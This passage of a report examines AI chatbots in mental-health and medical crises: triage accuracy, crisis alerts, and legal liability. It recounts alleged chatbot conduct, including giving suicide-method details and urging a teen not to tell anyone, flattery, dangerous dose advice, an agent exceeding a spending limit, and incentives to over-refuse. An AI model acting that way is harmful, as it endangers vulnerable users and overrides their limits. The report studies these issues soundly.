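|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% | Not possible |

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9). In all 23, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours and expressed high confidence. They often recognised that the person was getting much worse but treated the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as reassuring. When the researchers instead defined an emergency as a case that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as one, the chatbots missed 8.1%.

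All the other errors were on the cautious side, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to exaggerate the most in other cases. The low score for the second level is partly due to differences of opinion, since clinicians also agreed less about the middle levels. But chatbots did worst at that level even on cases where the clinicians mostly agreed.

These results are much better than ChatGPT Health's 51.6% miss rate on physical emergencies, but the test was also easier because the typical message was 564 words long and left nothing out. A person in crisis may write only one line, so a chatbot has to ask the right questions, which this test did not allow. The test also used the underlying models without the safety systems that companies add to consumer products, so the figures could be too high or too low for the assistants people use.

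A test of ChatGPT itself gave a worse result. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a group at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT then missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. The testers played teenagers with conditions including psychosis, mania and eating disorders, and some of these cases may have been less clear than the emergencies in Weilnhammer's study. Tom Siegel, who led the research, told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that answers in a crisis had generally become shorter and better in substance.

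Specialists sometimes disagree about what a good reply is. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-5 scored 91% on an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for its previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use.

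### Why long conversations are harder

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that he started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. In December he told ChatGPT that knowing he could end his life calmed him. ChatGPT allegedly replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". Over the next few months it allegedly gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes along with crisis resources.

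Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him. If the account is accurate, he was close to involving another person, and the assistant talked him out of it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

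OpenAI acknowledged a weakness of this kind on the day the Raines filed their suit. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

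The statement includes no explanation for this, but several are plausible. The assistant may overlook one alarming sentence from last month among hundreds of later messages, or may not have access to it if the user has started a new chat. After weeks of intimate replies, it may be more likely to write another than to suddenly refer the user to a stranger. The user's later questions, such as one about when the rest of the family will be out, may also look harmless on their own.

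In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that the assistants had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. Harrison Dupré, in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, quotes the testers' finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer, more realistic conversations. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the test predated important updates and that it trains its AIs to connect teens with expert resources and support.

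OpenAI has since reported progress in its own tests, estimating in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

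The May updates raised the rate of safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, the rate rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries ChatGPT uses in later chats scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a false note in one could still make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal.

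### Helplines, reviewers and alerts

A helpline number is the easiest help to offer. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to a directory of helplines elsewhere. An unnecessary referral does little harm and doesn't compromise the user's privacy. But the user has to call a stranger when that may be hardest, and Platformer notes that people can easily ignore such messages. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to reach a mental health expert, a hotline or an emergency contact.

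ChatGPT now has two kinds of alert that don't depend on the user making contact. One is for teenagers (OpenAI, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*). The other is for adults and began rolling out on May 7 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

| | Parental alert | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert | A parent or guardian whose account is linked to the teen's | One adult whom the user chose beforehand and who accepted |
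| What can trigger it | Serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or closure of the teen's account over violent content | Serious self-harm concern |
| Who checks it | Trained reviewers for self-harm and disordered eating | Trained reviewers, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target |
| What it includes | A brief description of the concern, without the conversation | The general reason for concern, without the conversation |
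| Who can end the arrangement | Either side, but the parent learns if the teen unlinks | Either side |

Before the reviewers look at an adult's case, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person, so the user can reach out first. An hour may be too long for someone who is about to act, even though it is fast for a company that has to read and judge a conversation.

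These alerts also have to be set up before a crisis. A Trusted Contact has a week to accept the invitation, so someone who sends it during a crisis may have nobody for ChatGPT to alert. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that a person in crisis may also find the setup difficult. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers without a linked parent get the other protections but no parental alerts. The institute's testers also registered accounts as adults and told ChatGPT they were 13, and those accounts never switched to the teen version.

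#### Testing the parental alerts

In the institute's test of parental alerts, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Even an hour of such talk did not trigger one, Fowler (2026) writes for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

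In a teen safety test of ChatGPT, 450 prompts triggered two alerts to parents, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Two in 450 is not the detection rate, because one conversation contains many prompts and only some would justify an alert.

OpenAI told NPR that alerts take several hours to start working after accounts are linked and that the testers had not waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. The delay probably explains some of the missing alerts, but a parent who links an account because they are already worried needs to know about it. It is also unclear whether the automated system missed these conversations or a reviewer read them and decided against an alert, perhaps because they looked like a test.

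#### Calling the emergency services

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for privacy. For teenagers, it was still working out when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves if they think their child is in immediate danger.

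Deciding whether to report a potentially violent user to the police is hard even with human reviewers. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers read the conversations and banned the account, but OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required before telling the police. It later promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. A lower threshold would identify more future attackers, but it would also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

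### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when the danger is rare. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in danger in a given week, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are in danger, and the detector flags 1,425 of them and misses 75.
- 998,500 are not in danger, and the detector flags 9,985 of them.
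- The share of alerts that are right is 1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) = 12.5%, or one in eight.

The 0.15% matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It only roughly approximates the share in danger, because some of these users may not be in immediate danger and other people who are in danger only hint at it or never mention it. OpenAI also has to detect such conversations to count them, so false alarms can distort the estimate. The 95% and the 1% are assumptions, but OpenAI describes the same trade-off and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

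ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a detector like this would flag more than 11 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 24,000 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its reviewers for Trusted Contact as a small team, so it must either send them far fewer cases or have them review only users who have signed up for alerts.

Waiting for several signs before flagging anyone would reduce the number of cases sent. This could explain why testers got alerts only on accounts with weeks of history. It would spare many parents a false alarm but miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night they are in danger.

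Human review and voluntary enrolment can both make alerts much more accurate. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the correct flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. Alternatively, suppose there are no reviewers, but the detector covers only people who have signed up. In this second case, assume 3% of those enrolled are in danger, because people with a history of crises are more likely to enrol. The table shows the results per million users.

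| | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | People missed | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, all users | 1,425 | 9,985 | 75 | 12.5% |
| Detector and reviewers, all users | 1,140 | 499 | 360 | 70% |
| Detector alone, enrolled users | 28,500 | 9,700 | 1,500 | 75% |

Review removes 95% of the wrong alerts, but it also dismisses alerts for 285 people who were in danger. Enrolment raises accuracy without changing the detector, but it doesn't help people who never enrol.

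The right response to an alert depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under the rule that Yamin and colleagues applied to hospital visits, responding to an alert with a one-in-eight chance of being right is worthwhile only if failing to respond to a real crisis is more than seven times as bad as responding to a false one. Giving a helpline number or asking directly about suicide easily meets this standard, because a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the user's time. A police visit may not meet it. When the chance is 70%, the standard is much easier to meet, and messaging a friend the user has chosen is reasonable even if a false alarm would be embarrassing.

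The calculation assumes that the response helps. A correct alert may achieve nothing if the person alerted is asleep, or panics and shouts.

### Protection and privacy

The most intrusive response is a police visit. If the police visited everyone the detector in the example flagged, seven visits in eight would be to people who were not in danger, such as a novelist working on a dark chapter or a widow describing her grief. Even a justified visit can frighten or humiliate someone, and it may discourage them from asking for help again. But for a person who is alone and about to act, a visit may be the only response that arrives in time. These are good reasons to reserve police visits for cases where a human has confirmed an immediate danger and nobody closer can help.

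#### When the contact is part of the danger

An alert can make things worse if it goes to someone who is harming the user. For example, a teenager may be thinking about suicide because the linked parent is violent at home. The alert leaves out the transcript, so it doesn't show what the teenager said about the parent, but it still reveals that the teenager has been confiding in ChatGPT. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, who might ask why.

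In 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact with parental oversight. According to OpenAI's current help page, a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Letting teenagers add a second contact, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help some of them, provided the parent could not veto the choice.

Adults choose their own contact, which avoids most of this problem. A controlling partner could still insist on being the contact, and a contact who was safe when chosen may later become unsafe. Users can change or remove the contact in their settings, though a partner who checks their phone might notice.

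#### People who stop confiding

Some people talk to an assistant because they want to keep what they say private. In KFF's survey, more than a third of people who used AI for health named privacy as a major reason for doing so. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend.

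Her case supports both sides of the argument. Only ChatGPT could have alerted anybody, and an alert might have saved her. But if she had expected one, she might not have told ChatGPT either, and then it couldn't have encouraged her to get help. It would be useful to know how many people would keep quiet. In the example with a million users, if alerts made 300 of the 1,500 people in danger stay silent, the detector would miss about 285 people it would otherwise have caught, as many as the reviewers drop. Some of those 300 might talk to a friend instead, which could be better for them.

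The conversations are not completely private even without alerts. OpenAI's data request policy (2026) allows the company to give user data to authorities who request it if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Users who know this may already be disclosing less.

#### Asking in advance and responding in stages

Choosing a contact in advance answers several of these objections. The user agrees to the alert while well, picks somebody safe, and knows what that person will learn. As with the agent that reorders medicine, the user sets the limits before anything goes wrong. But some of the people most at risk have nobody to name, and others will not think they need a contact until they are in danger.

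A system can also respond in stages, so that users lose privacy only as the evidence gets stronger:

1. After a vague sign, the assistant asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. The answer also gives it better evidence than the first message did.
2. If the person might be at risk, it offers a helpline and helps them write to someone they trust.
3. If the signs are serious, it tells the person that it may alert their contact, and a trained reviewer decides.
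4. If a reviewer believes that someone's life is in immediate danger and no contact responds, the company calls the emergency services.

OpenAI already does something close to the first three steps for adults who have enrolled. The warning in the third step gives the person a chance to correct a mistake or make the call themselves, but it also gives someone determined to die a chance to deny everything or act sooner. The fourth step needs the person's location and someone local to send, which a company with users in nearly every country may not have.

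The company's own reviewers still have to decide the borderline cases, and the company may worry about bad publicity as well as the user's safety. For threats of violence, *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes that the law require companies to report clear threats to the police and that an independent body of experts decide the difficult cases. Experts would probably judge these cases better, but they would have to read the same private conversations, and do so within minutes if the user was in a suicidal crisis.

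## Who is legally responsible when reliance ends in harm

When a user comes to harm, American courts decide who pays mostly under *tort law*, the law of civil wrongs. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how plaintiffs now apply existing tort doctrines to dangerous conversations with language models.

Suppose the man with the tight chest, who takes one 5 mg blood pressure tablet a day, tells his assistant that he feels dizzy when he stands up. It replies that half a tablet would be reasonable for a few weeks and that he needn't bother his doctor. He halves the dose. Three weeks later he has a stroke and can no longer work.

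### Five legal theories

| Theory | What he must show | What he would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed him reasonable care, fell short of it, and so injured him | It let the assistant suggest doses with no check |
| Defective design | The product's design was unsafe and injured him | Training that favours agreeable answers |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk, and an adequate warning would have prevented the injury | Nothing told him that the assistant gets doses wrong |
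| Unlicensed practice of medicine | The company did what only a licensed professional may do, and injured him by doing it badly | The assistant chose a dose for him personally |
| Deceptive marketing | The company made a misleading claim, and he lost money because of it | Advertising that called the assistant reliable |

For negligence, the best-known test of carelessness comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

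*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the company could send everyone who asks about changing a prescribed dose to a pharmacist. This would cost $2 million a year and prevent five injuries worth $1 million each. Leaving it out would be careless, because $2 million is less than $5 million. Courts rarely do the sum, but lawyers on both sides argue about its three terms.

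The man must also show that the company owed him a duty of care. This should be easier for him than for a stranger hurt by a user, because he was the company's own customer and described his plan to the assistant. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and was not obliged to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

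Plaintiffs have reason to claim defective design because it falls under *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

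A plaintiff has to blame the way the company built the assistant, not just one wrong answer, so these complaints focus on engineering. According to PPC Land, the complaint over Sam Nelson's overdose challenges five features of GPT-4o: its memory, its human-like manner, its flattery, a short context window that let earlier warnings drop out, and its habit of prolonging conversations.

The company will ask what safer design was available. The man may struggle to name one, because a change to training affects every answer. A model trained never to suggest a dose, for example, may also become worse at explaining a prescription. His lawyers would look for a narrow, tested fix, such as the single instruction about missed emergencies that made GPT-5-mini more cautious in the study by Yamin and colleagues.

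A claim for failure to warn depends on what the company knew. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, Judge Richard Seeborg noted that what a company knows about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knows about the risk of harm to others. By the same reasoning, a company could know that users discuss suicide without knowing that they change their medicines. The man must also show that he would have followed a better warning. Experiments in which disclaimers had little effect would help him argue that a general notice is inadequate, but they would also help the company argue that no notice would have stopped him.

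The families of Nelson and Bowen Wan both allege unlicensed medical practice. In Wan's case, the allegation rests on the tapering schedule, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Practising without a licence is mainly an offence for the state to prosecute, and it doesn't automatically entitle a patient to damages. In 1926, New York's highest court held that a patient injured by an unlicensed chiropractor still had to prove poor treatment, though the legislature later relaxed that rule. The theory helps a plaintiff mainly because a jury may then compare the assistant with a doctor instead of a medical encyclopedia. Similarly, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the complaint says that ChatGPT passed the bar exam but that no state has admitted it to practice.

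The man would probably recover the least by suing for deceptive marketing. Under California's unfair competition law, a private claimant must have lost money or property and can usually recover only what they paid, perhaps a few months' subscription. States have more to gain from such suits because they can seek penalties and court orders without proving that a false statement injured any particular person.

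### Causation when the user chose to act

The man has to prove that he would probably not have had the stroke without the advice. Suppose that 4 in 10,000 men like him have a stroke within three weeks on the full dose, and 5 in 10,000 on half. Of every five strokes on the half dose, four would have happened anyway, so the chance that the lower dose caused his is

(5 − 4) / 5 = 20%.

Civil courts generally require a more than 50% chance that the advice caused the harm. With only these figures, he would lose even if every doctor agreed that the advice was bad. In general, if a change multiplies the risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a given injury is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds 50% only when *R* is above 2. Personal evidence can shift the estimate, such as home readings showing that his blood pressure jumped after he halved the tablet.

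This will matter in Wan's case, because sudden death also occurs in people who take their epilepsy medicine. If stopping the drug tripled a patient's risk, the chance that stopping it caused the death would be 67%. The family must also show that the patient would have stayed on the drug without the assistant. If that is 70% likely, and the two estimates are independent, the chance that the advice caused the death is 0.67 × 0.70, or about 47%. Jurors won't multiply percentages, but defence lawyers can dispute both claims. They can cite Wan's earlier attempts to stop her medicines as evidence that she might have stopped without the assistant.

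The company may also argue that the man's own decision broke the chain of causation, but that argument is fairly weak here. A later act usually breaks the chain only if it was unforeseeable, and it is foreseeable that someone told that half a tablet is reasonable will take half a tablet. Suicide cases are harder for families because courts have traditionally treated suicide, with exceptions, as a deliberate act that breaks the chain. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that many factors influence a suicide.

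His choice is more likely to reduce his damages than to defeat the claim. If a California jury puts his loss at $1 million and finds him 40% to blame, he gets $600,000. In many other states, he would get nothing if the jury found him mostly to blame. Jurors would have to decide how reasonable it was to believe the assistant. A company that had advertised it for health questions would find it awkward to argue that he was foolish to believe its answers.

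### What the company can say in its defence

Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented accusations against him. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which tell users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" and needs care when the stakes are high. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of such warnings and partly because the journalist who had asked the question did not believe the answer. The man with the halved tablet did believe the answer he got, and he was physically injured. Courts are reluctant to let companies use their terms to avoid liability for physical injury. It may also be unclear which terms he accepted. Eric Goldman, a scholar of internet law, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms and that much depends on how the screen looked.

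A warning helps the company's defense more if it appears in the conversation itself. If the assistant had told the man to ask his pharmacist first and he had ignored that advice, his case would be much weaker. But a warning helps less if the assistant then contradicts it. The Nelson complaint alleges that ChatGPT described how mixing sedatives stops people breathing and, in the same chat, recommended Xanax.

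A company can use *misuse* as a defence if it could not reasonably have foreseen how someone would use its product. OpenAI argued in November 2025 that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The argument is harder to make for questions about medicines, because OpenAI publicises how many people ask ChatGPT about their health.

OpenAI has also responded to the medication and drug cases by pointing out that the models involved are no longer available. Retiring a model doesn't defeat a claim for damages, because a court judges the product the person used, but it could weaken a request for an order to change the product. It also makes the facts harder to establish, since experts can't test a retired model unless the company has kept a copy. In California, a plaintiff suing under strict liability may use a later fix as evidence that the earlier design was defective.

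A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to PPC Land.

#### Free speech

The broadest defence is that an assistant's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment. AEI's article argues that if courts accept this defence, most tort claims will fail unless plaintiffs can meet the demanding test for inciting violence. The plaintiff in one suit over the Florida State shooting responds that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

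The defence fits medical advice poorly, because doctors also do much of their work by talking, and patients can still sue them over bad advice. A company can reply that an assistant is more like a book, which anyone may publish without a licence, but unlike a book, an assistant can recommend a dose based on one person's symptoms.

A related defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. An assistant writes its own answers, so the law may not cover them at all. The law has not always protected even social media companies, which mostly carry other people's posts. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again refused to let these companies use Section 230 to block claims that their platforms harm young people.

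#### Losing useful advice

The best policy argument against liability is that it would deprive people of helpful advice. Sending dose questions to a pharmacist would cost more than the $2 million, because some users would lose an answer they needed. If 100,000 people a year each lost something worth $50 to them, the burden would rise from $2 million to $7 million. That is more than the $5 million of harm the precaution prevents, so the company would not be careless to omit it.

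Liability also penalizes companies for harm without rewarding them for benefits. A company may owe a million dollars to a user whom its assistant persuades to stay home during a stroke, but it gets no reward for sending another user to hospital in time. It may therefore prefer an assistant that refuses too often. Doctors face the same imbalance and sometimes order needless tests because of it, yet few people think patients should be unable to sue. The imbalance is a better argument for a standard that weighs benefits, as negligence does, than for immunity. It is also a reason for companies to write narrow safeguards. A check that applies only when a user proposes to change a prescribed dose would block far less useful help than a refusal to discuss medicines.

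### Whether an assistant is a product

Strict liability generally applies to products and not to services or ideas. In a 1991 case, two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after they relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's content was not a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

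The main ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that its app was software and therefore not a tangible good. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

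Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) write in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the judge treated the app as a product for claims that alleged a defect in its design. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes the ruling similarly and notes that it did not address Section 230. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The case settled before anyone could resolve it, and one trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts.

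That distinction between design and ideas would split the man's claim. "Half a tablet would be reasonable" looks like an idea, like the advice in the mushroom book, while training that rewards agreement looks like design. But an assistant's design produces its words, so a lawyer can describe almost any bad answer as either.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. In a suit over another suicide, Google argued on May 15, 2026, that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). If the companies win this point, plaintiffs will be unable to claim strict liability but can still sue for negligence.

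### Where the cases stand

No ruling on the merits had emerged by December 1, 2026 in any of these suits against OpenAI.

| Suit | Filed | Court | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 26, 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Seven claims, including strict liability, negligence and wrongful death |
| Nelson | May 12, 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Nine claims, including unlicensed practice of medicine |
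| Florida | June 2026 | Florida state court | Deceptive practices and other state-law claims |
| Winters | July 2026 | California state court | Dangerous medical advice that delayed his care |
| Eight other states | October 14, 2026 | A court in each state | Mainly false claims of safety |
| Wan | October 27, 2026 | California state court | Wrongful death, including unlicensed practice of medicine |

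The Raine case is part of a coordinated proceeding. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number at 33 on December 1, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. One of the main questions for the court is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

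Coordination saves judges from hearing the same evidence dozens of times, but the claims still differ. A ruling that GPT-4o was badly designed for people in a suicidal crisis would only partly help Wan's family, because she was asking about a medicine.

Some of the families want more than money. In the Nelson complaint, the family asks the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent experts certify it as safe, and accuses Sam Altman personally of negligence. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* are also suing unidentified employees and investors who allegedly pushed for GPT-4o's early release.

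The eight states that sued in October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice. Iowa adds a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be. But together with Florida's suit, they put similar claims before nine state courts, which may well disagree with one another.

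Few of the court decisions so far address whether an assistant's advice was unlawful. The ruling in *Garcia* let claims proceed on the assumption that the allegations were true. In *Lyons*, Judge Seeborg only refused to put a federal case on hold for the state cases. The *Garcia* settlement establishes no rule, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

### The European Union's new rules

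European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still arguing about. The Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024 defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial later change can make one count as new.

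The man would have to show that the assistant was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but he would not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm.

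The directive also makes these things easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the man need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company must then rebut it. The company cannot use its terms of use to exclude liability. It also remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A court may reduce the award if the man was partly at fault.

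His claim would be weakest on whether the assistant's advice counts as software or as information. The directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product". In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court heard the case of a woman who left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a newspaper's health column had mistakenly printed "hours" instead of "minutes". The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An AI company would probably cite that case. The man could reply that a newspaper only prints a columnist's words, whereas the assistant's software produced the advice.

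The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help someone whose agent had only spent too much money.

### Agents and the law of agency

People have employed others to act for them for centuries, and the law has rules for when that goes wrong. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies these rules, and the economic theory behind them, to AI. Kolt's example is a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't specified which methods are acceptable, when the agent must ask for consent or whether it may hire other agents. Three old problems follow:

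- *Information asymmetry*: the agent knows more than the user about what it is doing. A man who asks his agent to find a clinic sees the booking but not the clinics it passed over.
- *Discretion*: no instruction covers everything, so the agent has to fill the gaps. If the clinic has no free appointment this week, it must choose between a later date and a dearer clinic.
- *Loyalty*: the agent may serve someone else's interests. It might favour a clinic that pays its provider for referrals.

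Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale. An employer can offer a human assistant a bonus, but an AI agent has no use for money. Training can reward it for good behaviour, though the provider controls the training and may reward the wrong thing, as happened with flattery. Monitoring an agent is difficult because it may take hundreds of steps in a minute, and its explanation may not match what led it to act. Enforcement is also difficult because an agent has no savings or reputation to lose, unlike a dishonest human assistant who can be fired or sued.

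Incentives and penalties influence the companies that build agents. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure based on the principles of inclusivity (considering the interests of people other than the user), visibility into what agents do, and liability.

#### Who pays for an unauthorised purchase

Suppose the man tells his agent to spend up to $20 on antacids, and it buys a $400 home heart monitor. If a human assistant had done this, the man would have to pay the shop only if the assistant had *apparent authority*, meaning that the man's own conduct had led the shop to reasonably believe he had authorised the purchase. He could then demand the money from the assistant.

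An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. The restatement also treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. The shop would therefore have a good argument that the man bought the monitor, much as if he had clicked the button himself.

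His best reply would be that the shop knew, or should have known, about the $20 limit. A signed delegation token like the one South and colleagues propose would help him greatly, because a shop that had received the limit could hardly claim it was misled. Without a token, the shop would see a valid card and a correct address but nothing about the limit.

His bank may not help either. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a charge isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That rule was written for people, so he can't be sure how it applies to a software agent he gave his card details to. In practice he would probably return the monitor, and in the EU he would usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase.

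If he cannot return the purchase, he can try to recover the $400 from the provider, for example by arguing that it promised a spending limit and failed to enforce it. Few people would go to court over $400, so providers face little legal risk from small errors, even common ones. Requiring the provider to refund any purchase beyond a recorded limit would be simpler, and would put the cost on the only party able to fix the software.

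### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are *fiduciaries*, who must put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies holding people's personal information should owe them similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposing a duty that would bar companies from designing tools or using data in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

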